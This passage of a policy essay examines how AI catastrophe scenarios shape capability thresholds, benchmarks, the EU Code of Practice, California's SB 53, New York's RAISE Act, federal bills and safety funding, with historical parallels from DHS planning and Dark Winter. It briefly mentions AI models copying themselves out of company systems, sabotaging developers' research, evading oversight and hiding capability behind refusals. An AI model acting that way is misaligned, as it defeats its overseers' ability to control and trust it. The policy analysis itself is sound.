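Outsiders can't easily check an expectation. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up their own work. That may be true, but the redactions leave legislators unable to judge whether the company declared the threshold met too early or too late. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which is a good reason not to rely on the company's judgement alone.

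### When the test and the scenario come apart

A threshold can remain in force after its test has stopped representing the scenario. One sign is that the test measures the easiest step. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, asked seven models to choose suitable software for biological tasks. Many scored about 80% when the question named a function, such as designing a protein. All seven did worse when they had to work out what a realistic research scenario required. A developer that asked only the simpler questions would overestimate how much the models could help someone with a real project.

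Scores can also understate a model's ability. The models often refused to answer the scenario questions, although Lee and colleagues found that refusals didn't explain the whole drop. A refusal reflects a model's safeguards rather than its ability. Zhang and colleagues scored refusals as zero when they tested models alone on one virology task, while *ABC-Bench* excludes refusals. If a developer counts refusals as failures, a dangerous model may appear incapable until someone gets around its safeguards.

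Another sign is that the people who cause concern don't resemble the novice in the threat model. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five risky cases of biological research that Anthropic found on its platform, all involving scientists. The novice trials can't show how much AI would help scientists. The five cases don't prove that scientists are the greater danger, since they ask far more biology questions than novices and so are more likely to turn up in any search.

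METR accepts that the laboratory trial directly tested only one threat model. It says teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define when the research is new. Novices may remain the usual actor in these tests partly because they are easier to recruit, even though EU rules now call for developers to match their tests to the actor in the scenario.

A harm may also drop off the agenda because it has no test. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps in public benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models. They checked an AI model's judgement against human experts on a sample of 597 questions, then had it sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice. They then grouped the questions under the code's four systemic risks, which are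 large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Some questions count towards more than one risk.

| Systemic risk | Questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% |
| Cyberattack | 1,595 | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% |

Even the 0.4% figure for loss of control overstates how much the questions cover that risk. Of those 844 questions, 813 concern human intentions or values, and most of these test knowledge of ethical theories. No question in the collection tests whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research. The manipulation figure is also misleading, because most of the questions it counts are about factual errors and social bias. Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, concern the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive.

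These results describe public, general-purpose benchmarks fairly, but they are a poor guide to how thoroughly companies test for weapons capabilities because they don't cover private tests. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that developers also use specialised evaluations, many of them confidential. They left SecureBio's tests out of the six benchmarks, although their own survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic used those tests.

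Other researchers have since started to fill the gap. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, selected 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, covering all four EU risks, and tested 18 models. They reworded the items and placed them in simulated work settings, since a model may have seen the original questions during training. When they counted only each model's worst response to an item, scores fell by 14 to 37 points. They warn that their coverage is uneven and is not a complete measure of systemic risk. In a survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what the scores meant, but only 10 said they understood what the scores did not represent.

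The EU and several companies list loss of control as a risk despite the lack of public tests for it. Prandi and colleagues counted more than 56,000 questions about bias, yet none of the companies' frameworks has a capability threshold for discrimination. OpenAI requires a tracked risk to be measurable, which can keep an untested harm off its list, but having a test is evidently not enough to get a harm listed.

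## Turning a scenario into law

A company can drop a risk from its own framework whenever it likes, as OpenAI did with persuasion. Lawmakers make longer commitments, and they have to define a catastrophe precisely enough that a company's lawyers can tell what the definition covers. The EU mainly used a list of risks, while California and New York combined a list of causes with thresholds for deaths and dollar losses.

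### The European list, draft by draft

The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

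Developers of these models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, but the Act's articles don't list them. The Commission left the list to a code of practice and appointed independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to draft it. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, governments, universities and campaign groups commented. The Code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are mandatory and took effect on 2 August 2025, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes. Regulators will presume that signatories following the Code comply with the Act, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls a strong incentive.

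The first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, had six systemic risks. The table shows what happened to them.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
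| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory | Part of loss of oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | For "potential consideration" | An example companies must draw on |

The drafters were unsure of their first list of systemic risks, so they asked readers what makes a risk systemic, which risks to add and what to do about AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected in its reply that the drafters were weighing probability against severity only implicitly (CDT, 2024). It asked them to do so explicitly, based on evidence, and to broaden the entry on discrimination.

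The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) set out the drafters' criteria for choosing risks and sorted the risks into two tiers. Companies had to treat five "selected" risks as systemic and consider a longer list of "additional" ones, such as privacy violations, major accidents and damage to human agency. Three practical criteria were that major international frameworks should recognise the risk, that a developer should be able to assess it, and that somebody should already have shown that at least part of it can be assessed. These criteria favour risks that companies and summits have already taken up.

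The second draft also made it harder for accumulating harm to qualify as a systemic risk. The first draft had listed "gradual" and "sudden" as possible speeds without favouring either, but the second counted "high velocity" as a reason to call a risk systemic. In the final text, speed is a contributing characteristic and not an essential one, so a slow harm can still qualify, though it lacks one of the characteristics that count towards classification.

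In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* moved discrimination off the compulsory list of risks. The drafters wanted to concentrate on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and they thought that other parts of the AI Act and EU laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets dealt better with the rest. They stressed that they still considered those other risks serious.

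### The fight over discrimination

Civil society groups disputed both reasons. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that the other laws leave large gaps. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished systems, such as a hiring program, not to the underlying model. A company that builds a hiring program on someone else's model may be unable to fix a bias in that model, and under the Code it gets little information about the training data. The platform law requires risk assessments only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The digital markets law does not require any assessment of fundamental rights.

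This convincingly answers the drafters' second reason. Their first is harder to dismiss, because the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" are in the Act. Small, old models can discriminate too, which suggests that discrimination doesn't come from a model being at the frontier. CDT replies that some of it does, citing research in which larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) cites a letter in which the Act's lead negotiators said that systemic risks could also arise just because many people use a model. Caroli helped write the Act as a European Parliament staffer, so her account is good evidence of what legislators intended, though a court would start from the Act's text.

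The drafters may also have applied their test unevenly. They kept manipulation, although Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) says there was no convincing evidence that the most advanced models play a major role in problems like online misinformation. Hugging Face, which hosts openly shared AI models, had the opposite complaint from the rights groups. It thought only cyber offence was concrete enough to measure and mitigate, and called loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than a plausible hazard. It suggested moving the other three risks to the optional list until the next review, because small developers had no established science they could use to show they had taken proper care.

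Hugging Face's argument about biology was soon out of date. It relied on a study that found no immediate risk from the models then available, and two months later Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help novices develop weapons. But Hugging Face was right that vague risks favour large companies, which can afford to produce some kind of evidence on any subject.

5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter from campaign groups and academics, quotes an explainer in which the Code's drafters said they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on a safety framework that "many companies are already using". The letter replies that all but one of those company frameworks made no serious attempt to address human rights or child abuse material. It also says the drafters were under "huge pressure" to shrink the Code so that more companies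 would sign.

### What a place on the list involves

The final Code, published on 10 July 2025, gave the campaigners part of what they wanted. It calls the four compulsory risks "specified systemic risks", according to the text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Companies must also list other possible systemic risks, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, child abuse material, the environment and concentration of power. They must then analyse each one and decide whether it is systemic.

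The four specified risks still have a privileged position:

| Stage | The four specified risks | Any other risk |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Always | Only if the company's own process finds the risk to be systemic |
| Scenarios, modelling and tests | Required | Required once the company has identified the risk |
| Capability thresholds | Required | The company may use other criteria if thresholds are unsuitable |

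The Code calls capability thresholds "systemic risk tiers". They must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company chooses the tiers itself, but must justify them, allow a safety margin and hold back a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. It must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier that any of them has reached so far.

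Suppose a company decides that its new model might discriminate against job applicants, but is no more likely to do so than older models. It could conclude that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and skip writing a scenario or running a test. It couldn't skip these steps for biological weapons, even if it thought the danger negligible. The EU's AI Office would receive the company's full report and could object. The public might never learn of the decision, because companies have to publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticises this limit on outside scrutiny.

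### How scenarios steer the work

For each risk it identifies, a company must write "appropriate" scenarios and base its risk modelling on them. The third draft required at least one scenario per risk, showing how the model could lead to harm. The final version lets the company decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them.

The scenarios affect how rigorously the company has to test. People can often get more out of a model by retraining it, giving it tools or rewording their requests, and the Code requires testers to be at least as good at this as the attackers in the relevant scenario. Testers have a fairly low standard to meet if the company describes a lone novice with a chatbot subscription, but they must match a state laboratory's engineers if it describes such a laboratory stealing the model. Other rules limit how far an undemanding scenario can weaken the testing.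 Testing must be state-of-the-art whatever the scenario, and the Code suggests at least 20 working days for most risks and methods.

In one place the Code specifies the attacker in enough detail for a security team to plan against. Companies must protect their models from outside thieves who are not working for a state. The glossary describes such thieves as roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend, who already have the infrastructure for a major attack but no access to the company. Companies must also plan for insiders, among whom the Code includes AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems.

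Scenarios also help to decide which models get lighter treatment. A company can call a model "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model if it meets three conditions:

1. The company does not foresee any materially different scenario for the new model.
2. The new model scores no higher on quick tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
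3. The company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

The reference model must either have gone through the full process or have been on the market before the Code came out, and the company must have no reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. The company doesn't have to use outside evaluators for a similarly safe model or publish a summary of its report on that model.

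The exemption makes sense for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model, since repeating every test would waste money. A company that has considered only one narrow scenario will easily meet the first condition, because it has thought little about what else might go wrong. The second condition is better protection, but a model can become more dangerous without scoring higher, for example if the company connects it to laboratory robots. The third condition should catch that if someone at the company thinks of it.

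### Counting deaths and dollars in America

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 defined the models it covered partly by whether they could make it much easier for non-experts to obtain CBRN weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. Until officials worked out better criteria, companies had to report on any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic codes of viruses, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

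President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set a lower limit of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower limit makes sense only as a response to worries about biology. Specialised biological models are much smaller than chatbots, so the general limit would have missed them. In 2024, for example, EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3, a model that designs proteins, with about 10²⁴ operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. The state laws that followed kept the 10²⁶ limit but have no separate one for biology.

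California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments with legislators. The legislature then replaced the act's definition of catastrophe with one very close to California's.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE, as first passed | RAISE, as amended |
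|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | More than 50 killed or seriously injured |
| Money | $500 million | More than $1 billion | $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Single incident | Not required | Required | Not required | Required |
| Causes | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model with limited oversight; comparable grave harms | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without meaningful oversight; a model evading control | CBRN weapons; crimes by a model without meaningful human intervention | As in SB 53 |

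The other conditions exclude more events than the death threshold does, though the threshold gets the most attention. SB 1047 covered "a series of cyberattacks" and had a final category for other harms of similar gravity, which could have included an unforeseen kind of disaster. SB 53 has no such category, which makes it more predictable for companies but excludes unlisted kinds of catastrophe regardless of the death toll.

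The definition also supports weaker requirements in SB 53 than it would have in SB 1047. The vetoed bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and report certain incidents to the state. A developer that published a poor framework and followed it might not violate the law. The fine is at most $1 million per violation.

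### Four cases under SB 53

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk", not "catastrophe", so the question in each of these invented cases is whether a foreseeable, material risk of such an event would meet that definition.

A single attack that kills 60 people meets the requirements for the number of deaths and for a single incident, but its cause must also be on the definition's list. The attack counts if a frontier model gave the attacker expert-level help in making a nerve agent, unless the model only repeated what the attacker could have found in substantially the same form on a public website. It would not count if the attacker used a rifle and asked the model to plan the route, because a person committed the murders with an ordinary weapon.

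**Thirty separate incidents kill three people each.** Ninety people die, more than in the first case, but no incident comes near 50 deaths, so this falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't define "single incident", so a lawyer might argue that one faulty model acting in thirty hospitals on the same night counts as one. If that argument fails, the developer had no duty to plan for the deaths as a catastrophic risk, but it may still have to report them to the state. SB 53 separately requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which include any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury. RAISE as first passed seems to have allowed adding victims together across incidents, and ten serious injuries on top of the ninety deaths would have reached its threshold of 100.

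**A fraud costs thousands of victims $1.5 billion.** The loss is large enough for SB 53, which lists theft by false pretences among its crimes, but the model has to commit the crime without meaningful human oversight. If criminals run the scheme themselves and use a model only to write their messages, the fraud does not qualify. If an AI agent finds the victims, deceives them and moves the money on its own, the fraud qualifies only if the thousands of thefts count as a single incident. They might if the agent ran one continuous scheme, but that would be very hard to argue if a thousand gangs each ran their own agent.

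Suppose ministries and companies slowly hand more and more decisions to AI, until people lose the habit of making them and nobody can take them back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) describes a scenario much like this. It meets no part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, because no one dies, no property is lost and there is no incident. SB 53 does cover a model that evades the control of its developer or user, but here the users gave up control willingly and the models did as they were told.

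The last case would be difficult in Europe too. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and each model in this case might still have a working off switch. A company could choose to identify the loss of decision-making as a systemic risk, under risks to society as a whole. The first two drafts of the Code mentioned human agency among the further risks to consider, but the final version does not.

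### The federal bills of late 2026

At the start of December 2026, Congress had three major AI bills before it. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The power to block models goes well beyond SB 53, which has no procedure for stopping a release. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

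They differ in when the government can step in, and this affects which scenarios they would help with:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form. The power to block a model could still stop one that helps people make weapons or break into networks, but the regulator would first have to decide what counts as dangerous.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This suits scenarios in which outsiders misuse the model. It would do less about a model that sabotages its developer's research before release.
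- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might notice such sabotage. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act's powers suit loss-of-control scenarios best. Liability for unintended actions makes most sense if the worry is what a model does on its own, and a limit on growth is an obvious response to AI that speeds up AI research. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, a long time if that research is already accelerating. None of the powers described here seems suited to accumulating harm, since a regulator deciding whether to release one model can't assess the combined effect of thousands of uses of many models.

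### Where the words came from

Some of the European wording can be traced to a promise by American companies. In July 2023, seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House they would test for ways AI could "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use". That October, the G7 countries used almost the same phrase in their Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers, but left out the comma after "design". Recital 110 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, repeats the phrase without that comma. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues confirm that the recital was taken "intentionally and almost entirely" from the Hiroshima code. The first draft of the Code of Practice restores the comma, listing "weapons development, design, acquisition, and use".

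This easily passes the first two checks for causation. The companies' promise came first, and the wording can be traced through each later document. The weapons scenario helped decide what the EU's rules list, but the EU might well have had some rules for these models without it. The European Parliament had voted for rules on them in June 2023, a month before the companies made their promise.

The path from scenario to law is shorter in the United States. SB 1047 and SB 53 both set their threshold at 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", an unusual phrase from Biden's executive order, and the causes of catastrophe listed in SB 53 broadly match the order's three dangers. But the scenarios did little to determine what the two Californian bills required. Both describe similar catastrophes, yet SB 1047 would have prohibited some releases, while SB 53 mostly requires paperwork. The governor's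 veto of SB 1047 explains that difference much better than the scenarios do. Comparing California with Europe is less helpful, because they didn't choose their scenarios independently.

The removal of discrimination from the EU's compulsory list is the hardest change to explain. Concern about bias was in the companies' promise, the Hiroshima code, recital 110 and the first two drafts, so the inherited wording can't be the reason. Company frameworks are a possible but uncertain reason. The drafters said they wanted to build on these frameworks, but still included discrimination in December 2024, after Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks without a discrimination threshold in 2023.

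Several more companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, published frameworks in February 2025, the month before the third draft came out. This made the industry's list look more like an established standard. The politics also shifted that month, when Vice President Vance attacked AI safety rules in Paris. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that a participant at a drafting workshop in March spoke of easing the demands on companies so that Europe wouldn't miss out on AI innovations. The drafters' own explanation, that they had read the Act's definition more strictly, is compatible with influence from either the new frameworks or the politics. Without the drafters' notes or interviews with them, we can't tell how much each one mattered.

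Later cases will be harder to trace because companies now take wording from the law. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a model published in August 2025 for developers to adapt, draws primarily on the EU Code and only secondarily on companies' existing policies. If a future bill matches a company's framework, the legislators may have copied the company, or both may have copied the EU Code.

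## Turning a scenario into budgets and staff

A law can name a catastrophe without funding preparations for it. The best record of planners trying to turn scenarios into spending comes from the United States. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and gave it billions of dollars for local police, fire and health services.

### Fifteen American disasters

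The White House's Homeland Security Council wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios for the new Department of Homeland Security. Twelve were terrorist attacks, including a nuclear explosion, an anthrax release and a cyberattack. The other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and a flu pandemic. According to *Homeland Security* (2005), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, the Council left out floods and industrial accidents partly because it thought the country already knew how to respond to them. Officials told the auditors they had considered how bad each event would be but not how likely it was, because they knew so little about the odds of terrorism.

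DHS turned the scenarios into a list of things to pay for in three steps:

1. It listed the tasks that each disaster would require and removed the duplicates, which left more than 1,600.
2. With state and local officials, it picked out about 300 critical tasks, such as those needed to save lives or prevent major damage.
3. It grouped these into 36 capabilities and published them in spring 2005 as the Target Capabilities List.

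The pandemic scenario, for example, produced tasks such as immunising people and managing public information. One of the resulting capabilities was mass prophylaxis, or getting preventive treatment to a whole affected population in time. States were supposed to compare their services with the list of capabilities and use federal grants to fill the gaps.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) says that the 12 terrorism scenarios skewed the list towards terrorism. The auditors' count suggests that the skew was small. They found that 30 of the 36 capabilities would help in any kind of disaster, and DHS estimated that about 80% of the tasks were necessary whatever the scenario. One expert told them that the emergency work at the Pentagon on September 11 had combined five familiar jobs: handling a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed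 structure, a crime scene and a crowd.

Five of the six capabilities specific to terrorism concerned prevention, such as gathering intelligence, which doesn't work against earthquakes. The sixth, protecting critical infrastructure, better supports Mengesha and colleagues' argument. DHS defined this capability as protection against attack, although many of the tasks involved, such as fitting shatterproof glass, also limit storm damage.

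### Where the grants went

The grants were skewed towards terrorism much more than the list was. In the 2005 fiscal year, Congress gave almost $2.4 billion to three programmes aimed at terrorism and about $960 million to programmes for all kinds of disaster, so the terrorism programmes got about 71% of the money.

The 15 DHS scenarios can't have caused most of the increase in grants, because it came before DHS published them. Between 2001 and 2005, the main state grant programme grew from about $109 million a year to almost $1.1 billion, and the programme for large cities grew from $21 million to $885 million. Congress wrote the focus on terrorism into the grants after the September 11 attacks. Those attacks probably also explain why 12 of the 15 scenarios concerned terrorism.

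The list doesn't seem to have guided the grants very firmly afterwards either. In *Spending Smarter*, Mayer and Carafano (2007) thought states should use it as a blueprint for their grants, but complained that DHS had done too little to help them. GAO had noticed the more basic problem that the Council chose the scenarios without regard to likelihood, so it was unclear how DHS could use them to decide which gaps to fill first.

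Local services felt that the focus on terrorism was taking resources from other work. When the auditors asked whether DHS's training, exercises and grants focused on all hazards, 31 of the 39 departments that answered said no, though the sample was not representative. Funding for all-hazards programmes also grew between 2001 and 2005, but more slowly, so for most of the period terrorism money added to other funding rather than replacing it. Grants to fire departments are the clearest sign of resources being taken away. They fell from $750 million in 2004 to $715 million in 2005, and the administration then proposed $500 million for 2006 while requesting about $2.6 billion for the terrorism programmes.

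Congress's auditors released their report on 11 August 2005, and Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast less than three weeks later. A major hurricane was one of the 15 scenarios. In 2004, the Federal Emergency Management Agency had run an exercise called Hurricane Pam that simulated a storm flooding New Orleans, but some of the follow-up work stalled for lack of money.

Katrina was only one reason that federal planning moved away from terrorism. President Bush had told DHS in 2003 to prepare for all hazards, and according to Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005), the department agreed to shift its focus in 2005 after local services complained. The hurricane made that shift much harder to reverse. In 2006 Congress passed the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, which, as GAO notes, required a national preparedness system for disasters. But states could still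 spend the largest grants on preparing for floods or storms only if the spending also helped them prepare for a terrorist attack.

### Dark Winter and the smallpox vaccine

On 22 and 23 June 2001, former senior officials met at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington, for an exercise called Dark Winter. They played the National Security Council during a smallpox attack, with the former senator Sam Nunn as president. In the scenario, the disease spread to 16,000 people in 25 states, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* (2002), and the country ran out of vaccine.

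The players could not have prevented the crisis. Lakoff, in *Unprepared*, a history of planning for health emergencies, explains that the exercise's designers studied 34 European outbreaks and took their transmission rate from one in Yugoslavia in 1972. They chose that rate because it would produce a cascading crisis, not because it was the most likely. They also gave the players only 12 million doses of vaccine. These choices are defensible in an exercise meant to expose weaknesses, but they make the exercise a poor guide to how much vaccine a country should buy.

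Three large programmes followed:

- **Stockpiling.** The government set out to buy enough smallpox vaccine for every American.
- **Vaccination.** In December 2002 President Bush announced a voluntary campaign that aimed to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers in its first phase. Fewer than 40,000 had received the vaccine by the end of 2003.
- **Project BioShield.** A law of July 2004 provided $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and drugs against biological and other weapons.

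It is tempting to credit Dark Winter with all three, but the order of events makes that unlikely.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1999 | Government biodefence experts agree that smallpox is the main biological threat |
| September 2000 | The government orders 40 million doses of a new smallpox vaccine |
| June 2001 | Dark Winter takes place |
| Summer 2001 | Nunn describes the exercise to a House hearing |
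| September 2001 | Terrorists attack New York and Washington |
| Autumn 2001 | Letters containing anthrax kill five people |
| November 2001 | The government orders another 155 million doses |

Smallpox was already a priority before the Dark Winter exercise, and the government had started buying vaccine. The exercise had little immediate effect. Nunn testified before the attacks (StrategyPage, *Terrorism*, 2001), but most people who heard about Dark Winter that summer were not very alarmed, according to the university magazine *Pitt Med*. Vice President Dick Cheney asked for a briefing only after September 11.

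The attacks therefore explain the timing and probably most of the money, but Dark Winter may have influenced what officials bought with it. The letters alone would have given officials reason to prepare for anthrax, which doesn't normally spread from person to person. Those who had watched the exercise's videos, however, had seen a contagious disease overwhelm the country. But the experts of 1999 might have persuaded officials to buy smallpox vaccine even without the exercise.

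BioShield fits the real anthrax attacks better than it fits the exercise. Its first big contract, worth about $878 million, was for an anthrax vaccine, though the government cancelled the contract two years later.

The vaccination campaign has the strongest link to Dark Winter, because Nunn had told Congress that emergency workers would need vaccinating before an attack. Even the campaign has a rival explanation, though, because it began as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, which officials suspected of keeping the virus. It was also the least successful of the three programmes. The government only had to sign contracts to build a stockpile, but for the campaign it had to persuade healthy nurses to accept a vaccine with known and occasionally serious side effects, against a disease that nobody had caught for more than 20 years.

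### AI money by scenario

Spending on AI risks is harder to trace, because the largest funders often don't divide their budgets by risk. Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It lists seven examples of its research areas: cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience. Alignment, control and autonomy mainly concern loss of control, but the institute doesn't publish what it spends on each area.

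The AI Security Institute's grants are easier to sort. Its Alignment Project, which is funded by several governments, companies and charities, offered £15 million when it opened (Research Connect, *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*). By March 2026 it had awarded £27 million to 60 projects (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*). Another programme gave about £4 million to 20 projects on what happens when hospitals, power grids and other systems come to depend on AI (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*). The UK government also announced a £5 million Challenge Fund for AI security research, which covers several threats.

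HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced much larger sums in October 2026. Biosecurity gets £165 million, with £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. Two cyber defence projects get £60 million and £70 million. The AI Security Institute gets an extra £120 million, which the announcement does not divide among risks, and a study of AI's effects on jobs gets £10 million a year.

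OpenAI and Anthropic together promised the new lab up to £200 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). This is mostly credit for using the companies' own models, along with privileged access and technical support. It probably costs them much less than £200 million, and the lab can't spend it on vaccine trials or biologists' salaries.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It set up an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million with several charities, according to its *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. In December 2025 the Forum announced 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names four topics (biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content) but gives no total for each.

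| Scenario | Amount | Programme |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | £165 million | UK biosecurity initiative, 2026 |
| Engineered pandemic | Up to £200 million, mostly in credits | OpenAI and Anthropic, for the UK lab |
| Cyberattack | £130 million | Two UK cyber projects, 2026 |
| Loss of control | £27 million | Alignment Project, first awards |
| Accumulating harm (closest match) | About £4 million | UK grants on systemic safety |
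| Accumulating harm (closest match) | £10 million a year | UK work on AI and jobs |
| Several at once | £66 million a year, plus £120 million | AI Security Institute |
| Several at once | £5 million | UK Challenge Fund |
| Several at once | More than $10 million | AI Safety Fund |

The British government's biosecurity initiative is about six times the size of the Alignment Project's first awards. This comparison exaggerates the funding gap between the two scenarios, because the institute also spends part of its core budget on loss of control. None of these programmes has a separate budget line for concentration of power, although the experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey ranked it close to weapons.

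The table omits the biggest private programme. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has initially committed $25 billion to two programmes, one on life sciences and the other on "AI resilience". It planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. OpenAI announced that the resilience programme would cover child safety, biosecurity and the safety of AI models, but did not give an amount for each. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* reports that the first $100 million went to medical research on diseases such as Alzheimer's.

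Smaller donors don't always name a scenario. According to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*, the foundation gave $3.4 million to study how well AI models' scores on biology tests predict what people can do in a laboratory. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. It is organised around who might act, so its grants could serve almost any scenario.

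### Did the scenarios move the money?

The AI Safety Fund is the best evidence that scenarios lead to funding. In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum said the fund's main purpose was to support tests for "potentially dangerous capabilities", according to a Forum notice (2024). The fund asked for proposals on biosecurity and cybersecurity only in late 2024, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published frameworks that covered both. The scenarios came first and these two topics match, but the same companies wrote the frameworks and paid into the fund, so their existing interests could explain both. Another of the fund's topics, synthetic content, has no equivalent among the frameworks' main categories.

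Britain's alignment grants suggest that the headline scenario does not always determine what gets funded. The government opened the programme after it had renamed the institute to emphasise security and added a team for criminal misuse. If the scenario had determined the funding, the institute's largest known grant programme would probably have been about crime or weapons. It more likely focused on alignment because the institute's researchers already worked on the problem, and several of its leaders had run teams at AI companies where it was familiar.

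The October package followed real events as well as a scenario. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that concern had grown after OpenAI and Anthropic models were involved in security incidents during testing. These incidents may explain why ministers wanted to announce something before the budget, but they don't explain how the money was divided. They concerned computer security, while the largest share went to biology, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026).

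Fear of an AI-assisted pandemic could explain that, but so could Britain's existing institutions. The government published a Biological Security Strategy in 2023, and pandemics had been near the top of its risk register for years. The new lab will work with the health security agency, the animal health agency and the defence laboratory, all of which predate ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic's offer may also have helped, since it let ministers announce a £300 million project for £100 million of public money.

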